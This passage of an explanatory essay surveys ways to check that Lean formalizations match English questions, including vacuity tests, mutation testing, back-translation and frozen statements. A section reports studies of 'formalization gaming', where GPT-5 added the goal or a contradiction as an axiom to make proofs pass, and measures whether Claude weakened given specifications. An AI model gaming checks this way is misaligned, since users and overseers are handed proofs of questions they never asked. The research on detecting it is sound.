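*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, June 2026) describes a method for "certifying" that a formal statement means the same as an English sentence. The method treats a statement's meaning as what follows from it and what it follows from. An AI model reads the English sentence and writes *probes*, which are claims that should or should not follow from it. The system translates the probes into Lean, discards any that do not compile, and tries to derive the rest from the formal statement. It then scores the results against the AI model's predictions. The system accepts the formal statement if the score is at least 0.93, rejects it if the score is below 0.78, and sends anything in between to a person for review.

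The certificate therefore shows that the consequences tested in Lean agree with what an AI model predicted from the English. This agreement is evidence that the formal statement matches the English, but it doesn't prove it. The regress also returns, because each probe is another formal statement that may be unfaithful, and the AI model may have misinterpreted the English.

Mohammad and Sheikh do prove a guarantee, under certain assumptions. Suppose that a formal statement contains an error and that each probe, chosen independently, has a probability of at least α of exposing it. The probability that k probes all miss the error is then at most

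> (1 − α)^k ≤ e^(−αk)

Using (1/α) · log(1/δ) probes is enough to keep this risk below δ. For example, if α is 0.31, 15 probes keep it below 1%. The guarantee holds only if α is greater than zero for the error in question and the prover finds every derivation that exists.

The value 0.31 is Mohammad and Sheikh's own estimate for the hardest class of errors, where the formal statement uses the wrong type of object. In a test with up to 32 probes per statement, the method detected about 90% of planted errors overall but missed 34% of this class. The formula predicts a miss rate of about 5% for this class even if only eight of the 32 probes targeted it. One likely reason for the difference is that 0.31 is an average, which can include errors that almost no probe exposes. Another is that the verdict depends on the total score, so a single failed probe may not be enough to reject the statement.

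The assumption about the prover causes a worse problem. A proved claim follows from every statement, so any two proved claims are provably equivalent, including the extreme value theorem and its version with swapped quantifiers. Mohammad and Sheikh call a statement faithful if it is provably equivalent to the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. The swapped version is therefore faithful by their definition, although they present it as an example of an unfaithful statement.

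A perfect prover would also get the same results for both versions, because from any theorem it could derive exactly those probes that are themselves theorems. The method can distinguish the two versions only because its prover stops after 30 seconds, and so finds short derivations but misses long ones. The guarantee, however, assumes that the prover never misses a derivation.

The method also accepted the false monoid version of the theorem on group homomorphisms. A better prover would have caught the error, because a false statement implies everything, including the probes that were supposed not to follow from it. Mohammad and Sheikh, however, believe no probe can detect this change. They recommend using the method to decide which statements experts should review first, and warn against treating its certificates as a replacement for that review.

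### Euler's polyhedron formula

If nobody can prove that a definition is right, people need some other reason to trust it. For De Millo and colleagues in 1979, the reason was use. Mathematicians read a theorem, restate it in their own terms, generalize it and apply it elsewhere. After enough of this, they come to regard its central concepts as stable. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces:

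> V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In November 2026, DeMillo and Lipton returned to the example in their critique of OpenAI's 722 papers. Euler took it for granted that a polyhedron is a single convex piece without holes or cavities, but nobody in 1750 had the concepts to state this properly. Later mathematicians found solids that break the formula:

- A picture frame with mitred corners and a sloping front and back has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.
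- A cube with a smaller cubical cavity inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

Mathematicians responded partly by "monster-barring", which means narrowing the definition to exclude an unwelcome example. DeMillo and Lipton write that reaching a rigorous definition took another hundred years of debate. They argue that mathematicians still need to search for such examples when a definition is written in Lean, and that mathematics is above all a search for the right definitions.

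Some of the predictions made alongside this argument have failed. The 1979 paper predicted that almost no theorem would ever be formally proved and that an automatic verifier would never approve a real program. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes the prediction about theorems and uses case studies to show that it is often practical for researchers to include checked proofs in their papers. DeMillo and Lipton still maintain that provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, although Lean has now accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But their argument about definitions does not depend on how hard formal proofs are to produce.

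In reply to the 1979 paper, Pollack argued that mathematicians can subject machine-checked proofs to the same social process. Different people can recheck a proof with different programs, and read and discuss the statement and its definitions.

Formalization also helps with this discussion by fixing one reading of the question that everybody can inspect. If Euler had used Lean, he would have had to define "polyhedron" before stating the formula. A definition broad enough to include the picture frame would have made the formula false, so Lean would never have accepted a proof of it, and a prover might have found the frame as a counterexample. If the definition had covered only convex solids, the formula would have been provable, and anyone could have seen the word "convex" in the code. Euler's readers had no such text to consult, so when they met the picture frame, they had to argue about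 whether it counted as a polyhedron.

Euler could not have used Lean to decide which definition of a polyhedron to choose. He had probably never considered picture frames, so he may have had no intention about them for a definition to match until somebody showed him one and asked. A user who asks an AI system a question can be in the same position. A formal statement has to treat the unconsidered case one way or the other, and the user may need to see the case before deciding which way is right.

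People can come to trust formal definitions by using them, just as they do informal ones. Thousands of theorems in Mathlib depend on its basic definitions, and a serious mistake in one of those definitions would probably have made some expected theorem impossible to prove. A definition that an AI system writes for a single question hasn't been tested this way. When stating a problem takes thousands of lines of new definitions, as the Hodge conjecture does, people have to rely on reading them carefully instead.

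## How can a single formal statement be tested?

Reading is the basic check on a formal statement. Several other checks can supplement it, and each exposes certain kinds of error.

### Reading the statement and its definitions

Some famous statements, such as Fermat's Last Theorem and Goldbach's conjecture, take only a few lines because Mathlib has everything else they need, while the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines of its own. Buzzard reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* that the file stating Axiom's classification of finite simple groups imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code from more than 900 other files, though only the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions affect the statement's meaning. Among other things, these lines define the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the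 definitions carefully.

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool that applies Pollack's rule automatically, listing the definitions to read and skipping the proofs. In a project on Carleson's theorem about Fourier series, one version of the main theorem depends on 1,963 items written for the project, and the tool leaves 5 to read. For a theorem about Brownian motion, it reduces 227 items to 14. The tool helps less when a project consists mostly of definitions, as in a cryptography project where it removed only 27% of the items on average. These figures don't measure how long the reading takes.

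The tool assumes that Mathlib and Lean's standard library are correct and leaves their definitions off the list. A formalizer can still misuse a correct definition. In Yanahama and Sannai's example, an AI system translates "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the type of number. Lean treats 3 and 2 as natural numbers, whose division discards the remainder, so the result is a provable statement that 3/2 = 1. Every symbol in it comes from the standard library, so a reader has to know the library's conventions to notice the mistake.

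### Proving known cases

People can test a long definition the way software engineers test a program, by trying it on cases where they know the answer. In July 2022, a team led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz completed a Lean proof of a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze, which says that certain groups, written Extⁱ, are zero. The theorem's statement depends on several thousand definitions, most of them from Lean's library. Commelin and Topaz (2023) point out in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* that malicious contributors could have made the theorem trivial by defining Ext to be zero in every case.

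The team therefore published a folder of examples with proofs. One shows that Ext¹(ℤ/nℤ, ℤ/nℤ) is a copy of ℤ/nℤ, the whole numbers modulo n. This group isn't zero when n is greater than 1, so Ext can't always be zero. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* goes through the folder, including a more powerful test of the real numbers. Lean's real numbers form an ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and every other field with these properties is a copy of them. Together, these two facts determine the real numbers completely, whereas the Ext example rules out one mistake.

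A formal definition can be tested with examples. Commelin and Topaz call this a "duck test", after the saying that something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. The examples are also formal statements that somebody has to read, but they can be much shorter than the definitions they test.

A definition can pass every test on a list and still fail on a case that nobody included. For example, a definition of a prime that admits 1 gives the right answer for every number from 2 upwards. Good tests therefore include extreme cases, such as 0, 1 and the empty set, and cases where the property should fail. According to *Formal Conjectures*, 2,144 of the collection's statements are tests and 608 establish basic properties of new definitions, together more than a third of the total.

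Cases that mathematicians have already solved can serve as tests for the formal statement of an open conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by 4, and the smallest undecided size is 668. If a prover refuted the formal statement for a smaller size, the definition would almost certainly be wrong.

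Equations can be tested with less work. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a project to formalize a standard reference work on special functions. The project's system converts each equation from Lean into a numerical program, evaluates both sides at sample points, and rejects the equation if they disagree. It can miss an error that occurs only at isolated points, and it doesn't detect when the Lean version covers too small a domain.

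### Trying to prove the negation

If a prover refutes the formal version of a known theorem, the formal version is wrong. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and refute the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations.

The negation has to cover the whole theorem, including its assumptions. Suppose the theorem says that C is true for every x that satisfies H. The correct negation says that some x satisfies H but not C. It is easy to write instead that C is false for every x that satisfies H, which is a different claim. If nothing satisfies H, a prover can prove both this claim and the original. The instructions for the prover *h1* (2026) recommend putting the original theorem, unchanged, inside a single negation:

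```lean
theorem foo.disproof : ¬ (∀ x, H x → C x)
```

A refutation shows that a statement is wrong, but not how to fix it. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a machine-translated problem in which four different primes, chosen from the digits 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, supposedly add up to 190. The only primes among these digits are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the prover could show that the sum isn't 190. The paper concludes that the sum should be 17.

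However, 190 is the answer to a similar puzzle, which is to use each of the eight digits once to form four two-digit primes and add them. None of the primes can end in 2, 4, 5 or 6, so these are the tens digits and contribute 170, while the units digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 contribute 20. If this was the original problem, the formalizer confused the primes with their digits, and replacing 190 with 17 would make the statement true but still unfaithful.

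A failed attempt to refute a statement is weak evidence that it is right. The statement may be true but too easy, or the prover may have missed a counterexample. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on the mathematics of machine learning, reports three false goals that survived several rounds of AI review. The AI agent kept proposing more drastic ways to restructure the unfinished proofs until a person constructed counterexamples. The project recommends rereading the statement whenever a proof remains unfinished for a long time.

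### Checking that the assumptions can hold together

Hardware engineers have worked on this problem since the 1990s. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, use the example of a requirement that every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment. A system that never generates a request satisfies this requirement vacuously. To detect this, an engineer can replace "acknowledgment" with something that never happens and run the check again. If the system still passes, the first result did not depend on acknowledgments.

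Gurfinkel and Chechik quote IBM researchers who found that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design, and that the cause was always a real problem. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial tools now include tests for vacuous passes as standard. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, a guide to software that verifies blockchain programs, describes one that adds the assertion "false" to the end of each rule. If the rule still passes, no input satisfies its assumptions.

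One way to test a formal statement in Lean is to replace its conclusion with "false" and look for a proof, which would show that the assumptions contradict each other. Mei and Douglas run a similar test on theorems that already have a proof. They replace the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and see whether the same proof still compiles. They added this test because of a formula about the zeros of Fresnel integrals. An AI judge had approved an English translation of the Lean code, but the theorem made two contradictory assumptions, that a list of zeros was complete and that it was in a certain order. The test can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use.

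An example that satisfies all of a formal statement's assumptions proves that they are compatible. For the extreme value theorem, the function f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1 is such an example. But some theorems have no such example. One way to state Fermat's Last Theorem is to assume that positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n at least 3, and derive a contradiction. These assumptions are incompatible, as they should be. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, also note reports that engineers don't consider every vacuous pass a problem.

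When a proof takes published results as assumptions, one of those results may be false. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a test in which a GPT-6 Astra agent had several hours to either prove the conjecture in dimension 60, which the team didn't think was possible, or find a counterexample to one of the published results. The agent didn't prove the conjecture in dimension 60, but it found wrong claims in two of the sources. A search for contradictions alone might have missed these errors, because deriving a contradiction from them in Lean would have been difficult.

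A statement can also be empty because its conclusion requires nothing. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists eleven suspicious patterns to check for. In one, the conclusion is just "true". In another, the conclusion is only that some object exists, with no required properties. In a third, the central concept itself is defined as "true", which is harder to spot because the theorem that uses it looks normal.

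### Trying a deliberately wrong answer

Mutation testing means introducing a mistake on purpose and seeing whether the specification rules it out. *MutDafny* (Amaral and Mendes, 2025) applies it to programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The tool makes 40 kinds of small change to a program. If the changed program still meets its specification, the specification may be too weak. Amaral and Mendes ran the tool on 794 programs, examined by hand some of the changes that the specifications failed to rule out, and found five weak specifications.

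This test finds omissions that the previous one can't. If a specification for a sorting program only requires the output to be in order, its assumptions are easy to satisfy, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it too. Certora warns that its test for impossible assumptions doesn't measure how much a specification covers, and refers users to mutation testing for that. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) applies mutations to eligibility rules even after two AI agents have agreed on a formal version, which can expose a mistake both agents made.

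A mutation can also cause a false alarm. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out that if a task has several correct answers, a mutation can turn one into another. In that case, accepting both is not a flaw in the specification.

With a mathematical theorem, the tester can delete an assumption that should be necessary and see whether the statement is still provable. The extreme value theorem with swapped quantifiers fails this test, because its proof still works without compactness or continuity. But an unnecessary assumption doesn't always indicate an error. Mei and Douglas's library includes the formula

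> Γ(s) · Γ(1 − s) = π / sin(πs)

for complex numbers s that are not integers. In ordinary mathematics, the formula makes no sense at an integer. In Lean, both sides are 0 there by default, so the formula is provable without the assumption. The version with the assumption is still faithful.

### Translating the code back into English

Someone who can't read Lean can compare the original question with an English translation of the code. The translator shouldn't know the original question, because it might then repeat the question instead of translating the code. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), the translator sees only the Lean code. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tells the translator to reproduce any discrepancy instead of correcting it. Mei and Douglas also hide the comments in the code, which often describe the intended meaning.

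*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* then has a judge check whether the translation implies the original and whether the original implies the translation. If only the first implication holds, the Lean statement is stronger than necessary, which is acceptable when the user wants a proof. If the first does not hold, the statement normally fails. These projects use AI judges, but the person who asked the original question can make the same comparison.

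Combining checks lets fewer errors through but causes more false alarms. Mei and Douglas tested a combination of direct AI review, back-translation, numerical evaluation and the placeholder test on three labelled datasets. Between 1.9% and 9.2% of the statements it accepted were incorrect, compared with 4.4% to 15.7% for GPT-5.5 alone. It also rejected between 14.7% and 45.1% of the statements labelled correct, compared with 8.0% to 17.6% for GPT-5.5. Some of these rejections were justified, as experts who reviewed them found 61 defects among the statements labelled correct in *Beyond Compilation*.

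### Six checks on Goldbach's conjecture

Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture, which requires p + q − n = 0 with truncated subtraction, is true but much too easy to prove. The version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros is false, so the checks give different results for the two statements.

| Check | Goldbach with truncated subtraction | Fermat with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Works if the reader knows how subtraction behaves | Works if the reader knows that ℕ includes 0 |
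| Known cases | Misses the error: 3 + 17 still works for 20 | Finds it: the known case n = 3 is unprovable |
| Negation | Misses it: the statement is true | Finds it: a = b = c = 0 |
| Assumptions | Misses it: n = 6 satisfies them | Misses it: n = 3 satisfies them |
| Wrong answer | Finds it: 3 and 3 pass for 20 | Finds it: three zeros pass as a counterexample |
| Back-translation | Works if the English explains the subtraction | Works if the English mentions zero |

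A wrong pair exposes the error only if its sum is too small. The pair (17, 17) is also wrong for n = 20, but 34 − 20 is 14, so it correctly fails the formal statement. Deleting the assumption that n is even also exposes the error. The real conjecture would then be false, because two odd primes never add up to an odd number, but the proof with 3 and 3 still works.

### Linking a paper to its code

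A paper may contain dozens of definitions and theorems, and somebody has to find the Lean version of each one before checking it. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026) present LeanTrail, a tool that searches a project for likely matches. An AI model judges whether a Lean statement matches the paper. An ordinary program checks whether the statement's proof is complete, so a mistake by the model can't make an unfinished proof count as finished.

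In a test on 98 items from three projects, LeanTrail correctly classified 91.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. These results are less impressive than they sound, because 50 of the items had no match to find and only 7 had a faithful statement with a complete proof.

Gemini overstated the coverage of 4.4% of the items, and 17.9% of the items it reported as fully formalized were not. GPT-6 Sol never overstated coverage, but it recognized only 52.4% of the fully formalized items, rejecting others over immaterial differences such as a rounded threshold. Gemini's mistakes are more dangerous for a user who plans to rely on a theorem. In one real mismatch from the test, the theorem required a single constant that works in every case, but the Lean version introduced the constant after the set and the number it applied to, so the constant could depend on both.

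*PaperFormalizer* (2026) lets a paper's author check the assumptions of a Lean theorem without reading the proof. It displays each one beside the matching assumption in the paper and marks any that the paper doesn't mention, so the author can confirm them one by one. If a sentence has more than one plausible meaning and the context doesn't settle it, the system stops and requests clarification.

Its developers tried it on one of their own papers, about the effects of treatments in extreme events. Five of the seven results were false as printed. The developers accepted weaker versions, and Lean then verified all seven, although one estimate relies on a cited result that the code assumes. The system also made 94 readings explicit for the authors to inspect. The authors had to settle four further points, including whether a certain constant could depend on the sample size, which the paper didn't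 say.

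## Who should write the formal question if the prover is not trusted?

Suppose a user asks an AI system a question in English, and the system writes the formal statement, searches for a proof and returns both. If its developer rewards it for proofs that the checker accepts, it does best when the statement is easy to prove, but the user needs a statement that is faithful to the question. When the faithful statement is hard to prove, the system has an incentive to write an easier one. The checker can't detect this because it never receives the question.

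A system can return the wrong formal question without intending to deceive anybody, because AI translations vary from one attempt to the next. When researchers gave the same logic problems to AI models several times, the premise "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a claim about at least one person in one run and about everybody in another. The second version assumes much more, so more conclusions can be proved from it. A system that tries several translations and returns the first one with an accepted proof will therefore tend to return the second version.

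Retrying increases the number of wrong answers. In the earlier example, 70% of translations were faithful and 10% were easy misreadings, and the prover succeeded on 5% of the faithful statements and 90% of the easy misreadings. With one attempt per question, the user receives a proof of an easy misreading for 9% of questions and a proof of the right statement for 3.5%. If the system makes up to 20 independent attempts and stops at the first accepted proof, these figures rise to about 67% and 26%. Training can have a similar effect without retries, because rewarding accepted proofs also reinforces the translations that led to them.

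Selecting for accepted proofs can therefore mislead a user even when every attempt is honest. The Lean Language Reference calls an attempt honest if it may contain mistakes but isn't meant to trick anyone.

### Models that translate and prove

In April 2026, researchers reported a test of whether AI models exploit this freedom, which they call "formalization gaming". They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems, each with some premises and a conclusion in English, and asked them to work out in Lean whether the conclusion follows. The models wrote the premises as axioms, so a model that couldn't derive the conclusion could simply add another axiom. The researchers' example of an invented axiom is "Tweety flies". A minimal Lean version would be:

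```lean
axiom Animal : Type
axiom Tweety : Animal
axiom Bird : Animal → Prop
axiom Flies : Animal → Prop
axiom premise : Bird Tweety
axiom extra : Flies Tweety
theorem goal : Flies Tweety := extra
```

The first four lines introduce animals, an animal called Tweety, and the properties of being a bird and of flying. The fifth line states the problem's only premise, that Tweety is a bird. The sixth adds an invented axiom, `extra`, and the last line uses it to prove the goal. Lean's list of axioms is less helpful than usual here, because even a solution with no invented axioms would rely on some beyond the standard three. The list would include `extra`, but a reader would have to notice that it matches none of the English premises.

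In three versions of the test, the model translated and proved in a single response. In the first, it could answer true, false or uncertain. In the second, the researchers told it to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in another, and let it report failure. The third added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

The researchers found no evidence of systematic gaming in these three versions. The code compiled in 87% to 99% of cases, and when a model gave a definite answer, it was right 94% to 98% of the time. Models asked to prove a conclusion that didn't follow usually reported failure. If a model were willing to prove anything on request, it would often prove both a conclusion and its negation. After the researchers excluded problems with faulty premises or labels, models proved both in 32 of roughly 1,200 combinations of problem, model and prompt. Several of these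 involved an ambiguous question or a goal that the model had negated by mistake.

The hint may have had some effect. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, classified the translation as unfaithful in 8 of 40 wrong answers without the hint and 17 of 49 with it. The judge mostly examined wrong answers, so it could have missed unfaithful translations that led to right answers. The test also did not penalize models for reporting failure. A system trained to produce accepted proofs might report failure less readily, and newer models may behave differently.

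Splitting the task into two steps didn't solve the problem. In a fourth version, the model first wrote the axioms and the goal, with "sorry" in place of the proof. In a second request, the researchers asked it to supply the proof without changing anything else. They classified 105 cases in which GPT-5 changed the file anyway. In 59 of them it added the conclusion as an axiom, and in 12 it added a contradiction, from which anything follows. The researchers judged only 2 of the changes faithful.

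The design of the test encouraged this. In the larger of the two problem sets, 131 of 203 conclusions were false or undetermined, so a faithful translation of the goal usually had no proof. The second request still required complete code with a valid proof, although the model could also answer "uncertain". The model could not revise its translation.

DeepSeek-R1 made a different kind of error on a problem with the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise as a claim about a place and the goal as a claim about an event. It had no premise connecting the two, so it added the goal as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated "Tokyo" as "the last Olympics", which made the premise and the goal the same formula, and answered "true".

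Comparing the files from the two steps reveals GPT-5's axiom, but not DeepSeek-R1's convenient reading, because DeepSeek-R1 changed nothing between the steps. Its answer also matched the expected one, so a test that scored only answers would count it as a success. DeepSeek-R1 was told in the first step to translate without predicting the answer, so the convenient reading may have been an ordinary mistake.

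### Weakening a specification that somebody else wrote

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup where the prover had a more direct opportunity to weaken the specification. Claude Opus 4.8 received 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with a formal specification of the correct behaviour. It had to write an implementation, get a verifier to confirm that it met the specification, and submit a patch that made the same change to the project. Claude returned the specification along with its code, so it could have deleted a difficult requirement and proved the rest.

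Ma and colleagues ran the test four times, which gave 2,000 submissions. Only one reproduced the specification's text exactly, but most differences were in things like comments, line breaks and variable names, so the researchers compared the requirements one by one. Each run had 7,079 requirements, including conditions on a function's inputs and outputs and guarantees that the program eventually stops. Claude kept between 99.9% and 100% of them in each run. It never dropped a guarantee of stopping, although the researchers consider dropping one the easiest way to make a proof succeed. Only one of the 2,000 submissions changed a requirement and still passed.

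This is good evidence that Claude rarely weakens a specification when it can succeed without doing so. It is weaker evidence about hard cases, because the typical attempt needed only one call to the verifier, and a model that has failed for hours has more to gain from a small change to the specification. A model that writes its own specification can also start with a weak one instead of weakening it later. The specifications Claude wrote for these bug reports often covered only part of the required behaviour.

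### Freezing the statement before the search

The usual remedy is to settle the statement before anyone looks for a proof, and then prevent the prover from changing it. Lean's comparator tool does this by keeping the user's statement and definitions in a trusted file called Challenge and the prover's work in a separate file called Solution. A settings file lists the axioms the prover may use.

Comparator replays the proof through the kernel, checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and confirms that everything the statement uses has the same definition in both files, according to a copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

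Comparing the definitions matters because a prover can change a theorem's meaning without changing its text. Suppose the Challenge file defines primes correctly, but the Solution file uses the faulty definition that counts 1 as prime. A theorem about primes would read the same in both files, but comparator would reject the Solution file. It would also reject the proof that Tweety flies, because `extra` isn't on the permitted list.

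LeanEval, a public leaderboard for AI provers, enforces the same separation. According to Lean's instructions for competitors, LeanEval copies only their proof files into a clean version of the problem's folder and ignores everything else they send. A competitor who edits the statement therefore changes only their own copy. Lean also promises to review each new problem carefully before adding it to the benchmark, so someone other than the competitor has examined the statement.

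Users can depend less on the kernel by having comparator run a second, separately written kernel. According to Lean's documentation, only one of the two then has to be correct. The documentation also advises users to download a precompiled copy of Mathlib only if they trust that nobody has tampered with it, for example by changing a definition. Because a changed definition can change what a statement means, freezing the statement also requires freezing the libraries it refers to.

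It also matters whether the formal statement was written before the proof. In the Lean community's chat archive, Jason Rute recommends comparator even to people who extract the Challenge file from a finished proof. They get a short file that is easy to inspect and a thorough check of the proof. But the conflict of interest remains, because the system could have adjusted the statement to fit the proof. A reader should examine such a statement as carefully as any other that the prover wrote.

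### An Olympiad problem for AlphaProof

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searched for the proofs. It solved three of the six. One of these asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n, the following sum is a multiple of n:

> ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers. For example, α = 2 gives 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n. But α = 1 fails at n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3 is odd.

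The translators wrote the question in Lean, and AlphaProof supplied the answer and the proof, so AlphaProof could not switch to an easier question. If the translators had mistakenly written "for some n" instead of "for every n", all real numbers would have qualified with n = 1, since any whole number is a multiple of 1. AlphaProof could then have proved the answer "all real numbers", and Lean would have accepted the proof. An Olympiad is unusually well protected against such mistakes because the problems are short and the organizers already know the answers.

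A prover can still exploit a mistake in a frozen statement. In *h1*, a prover attempted 236 open problems from the Formal Conjectures collection, using statements that other people had written. It settled eight and produced short disproofs of several faulty statements. One of these statements was a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked an assumption. Mathematicians have known since the early 2000s that the conjecture is true, so the disproof had to mean that the statement was faulty. If a problem is still open, a short disproof of a faulty statement could be mistaken for a discovery.

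Freezing the file also doesn't stop the prover from filling an answer slot with a restatement of the question, such as "the set of all α with this property". Axiom Math's *verify proof*, which documents a similar checking tool, says the tool doesn't check the form of an answer because people disagree about what counts as a proper one.

### Degrees of independence

A formalizer is least independent of the prover when a single model does both jobs in one session. If a proof fails, the model knows which requirement caused the difficulty when it revises the statement. In software, it may also have seen its own solution. Ma and colleagues required Claude to write a specification, a verified implementation and a patch, and in about three quarters of cases it started editing the project before it had a verified implementation. A specification written in this order may describe what the new code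 does instead of the behavior requested in the bug report.

If a separate session of the same model writes the formal statement, it doesn't see the prover's failed proofs. In *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026), AI reviewers working in fresh contexts compare each statement with the source document before any proof search begins. The formalizer must redraft any statement they reject. The system freezes approved statements, so the prover can add intermediate results but can't weaken the goal. In a test with GPT-5.5, an automatic comparison matched 75.7% of the system's statements to reference versions, compared with 72.9% when the model worked with only a terminal. The gain is small, and other parts of the system may account for it.

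Separate sessions of one model still share its training. If the model tends to misread a phrase, a reviewer running on the same model may accept the misreading. If the developer's rewards trained the model to write statements that are easy to prove, it will tend to do so in every session. DeepSeek-R1 produced its translation of "Tokyo" in a step that involved no proving.

A model from another developer has had different training rewards, and its developer gains nothing when the prover succeeds. For the 2026 Olympiad, for example, the company Axiom formalized the six problems, and h1, which researchers at Meta built, proved them all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But models from different developers have learned from many of the same textbooks and the same public Lean code, including its mistakes, so they may misread a question in the same way.

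The prover and the second model may also rely on the same definitions. If the prover's developer used AI to write the library that defines the question's terms, any errors in that library will carry over into a statement the second model builds on it. Mathlib still lacks many of the concepts that Browning and colleagues need to extend AnnalsChallenge. They suggest using definitions from Tau Ceti, a library managed by AI, but warn that their collection would no longer be trustworthy without careful review of every definition.

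The most independent formalizer is a person who has no stake in the prover's success. A person doesn't share the models' training and can ask the questioner what they meant. This is slow, and independence doesn't prevent mistakes, as the AI audits of AnnalsChallenge showed. A person who starts from an AI draft may overlook what it omits, and one who uses the prover's library depends on its definitions just as a model would. An employee who wants to announce a result has much the same conflict of interest as the prover.

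If the prover gets stuck or finds a counterexample, the formalizer may revise the statement, and often should, for example if it gives the extreme value theorem without the word "nonempty". But if the formalizer keeps revising until a proof succeeds, the process again selects for statements that are easy to prove, even though a person wrote every version. To limit this, the formalizer can justify each change from the original question and have someone who hasn't seen the failed proofs approve it. Keeping the earlier versions lets the user see which conditions changed before the prover succeeded.

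## Does comparing several formalizations catch the errors?

A user can have several formalizers translate a question separately, then have a prover try to show that the versions are equivalent. If the prover succeeds, the user proceeds with one of them. If it fails, the user checks where they differ and decides which one matches the question, or finds that the question needs rewording. The formalizers should be independent of the system that will later search for the proof, because that system could make the same convenient choice in every version.

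Software engineers compared formal specifications long before AI systems could write them. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a project whose engineers wrote two independent formal specifications and checked mathematically that they were consistent, so that they could fix mistakes before anyone wrote the software. In another project, one person wrote specifications in three different specification languages, so any misunderstanding that person had could have appeared in all three.

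A second formalization can expose mistakes even in statements that people have reviewed. Dai and colleagues compared an AI model's translations of 186 textbook exercises with a benchmark's reference versions. In 16 cases, the model's first translation compiled but an AI judge considered it different from the reference. When the model tried again with Lean's error messages, 14 of these disagreements disappeared. In the other two, including the exercise about 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, the reference was wrong.

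### A robot, a kitchen and an office

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, discuss an instruction from a benchmark of robot commands. With rooms in place of its labels, it reads: "First go to the kitchen, then proceed to the office and stay there." Two formalizers could reasonably translate it in different ways:

The loose formalization requires the robot to be in the kitchen at some time and in the office from some later time until the end. The strict formalization also requires that the robot is never in the office before its first visit to the kitchen.

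Every route that satisfies the strict version also satisfies the loose one, so a prover can show that strict implies loose. The converse is false, because a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then back to the office satisfies only the loose version. The user can choose between them by answering whether the robot may pass through the office on its way to the kitchen, without reading either formula.

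The benchmark's answer uses the loose reading. Saha and colleagues prefer the strict reading, because a person who writes "first" presumably means something by it. They removed every example with this kind of ambiguity from two benchmarks, 60 examples in all, or 31%. A formalizer trained on such a benchmark learns to choose the loose reading. If all the formalizers were trained on it, they would agree and nobody would notice the ambiguity.

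Both versions belong to a simple logic for describing sequences of events, in which a program can always determine whether two formulas are equivalent. Saha and colleagues' system turns each formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a sequence step by step and accepts or rejects it. It then searches for sequences that one automaton accepts and another rejects. If there are none, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the system can show a sequence on which they differ.

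Legal rules often fit another kind of logic, for which engineers use a program called an SMT solver. The solver searches for a situation that makes one formula true and the other false. It finds one or proves that none exists, but on harder problems it may stop without an answer.

Formalizations disagree much more often for real rules than for short commands. Saha and colleagues used four formalizers, made by running two AI models at two settings each. All four produced equivalent formulas for 86.7% of the robot commands, which average nine words, but for only 25% of 108 sections of Virginia's driving laws, which average 273 words.

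Asking a person about every disagreement would be slow, so AI judges examine the distinguishing sequences and the system tells the formalizers what to change. It reached a final formula for 107 of the 108 sections. For 106 of these, people looked at one sequence that the formula prohibits, and in 89 cases they agreed that the sequence would break the law. This is a weak test because a formula can be right about one sequence and wrong about others. The final agreement is also weaker evidence than initial agreement would have been, because the formalizers see each other's formulas between rounds.

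### Proving two Lean statements equivalent

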